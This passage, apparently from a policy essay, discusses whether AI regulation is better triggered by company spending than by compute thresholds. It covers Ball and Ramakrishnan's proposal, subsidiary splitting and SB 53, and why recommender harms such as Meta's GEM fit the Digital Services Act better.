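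Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge the same weakness. If dangerous abilities spread to many developers, they say, a rule for the largest companies would still be necessary but might not be adequate, and they "do not have any very good answer" for the rest. They suggest a separate company-based rule if only a few smaller firms are involved, and heavy investment in protecting critical infrastructure if many are. Some of their best evidence against compute thresholds comes from OpenAI's o1-mini and o3-mini, small models with strong abilities. A spending trigger covers those models because OpenAI made them, but it would miss an identical model from the small company in the example.

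Critics have also warned that a large developer could split its spending among subsidiaries to stay below the threshold. This objection is weaker, because courts and regulators already combine related companies in banking, labour and bankruptcy law, and only a handful of firms are near the frontier, so an artificial split would be easy to notice. SB 53 counts affiliates' revenue to prevent such splitting.

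The spending trigger doesn't cover the large company because the company's research isn't aimed at general abilities. A company-based rule therefore still needs a test of generality, but applies it to research budgets instead of finished models. Removing that test would bring the company under the rule, but the resulting duties, such as checking whether a model helps to make biological weapons, wouldn't address what the platform shows to teenagers. The Digital Services Act's duties fit that problem much better.

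Companies often develop both recommenders and language models. Meta does, so a spending trigger could cover it because of its language models. Ball and Ramakrishnan want the duties to address a company's risky activities as a whole. That would let a regulator examine GEM if, for example, a language model began to control which advertisements GEM delivered. A regulator concerned about the recommender's ordinary effect on users would still need a law written for that purpose.
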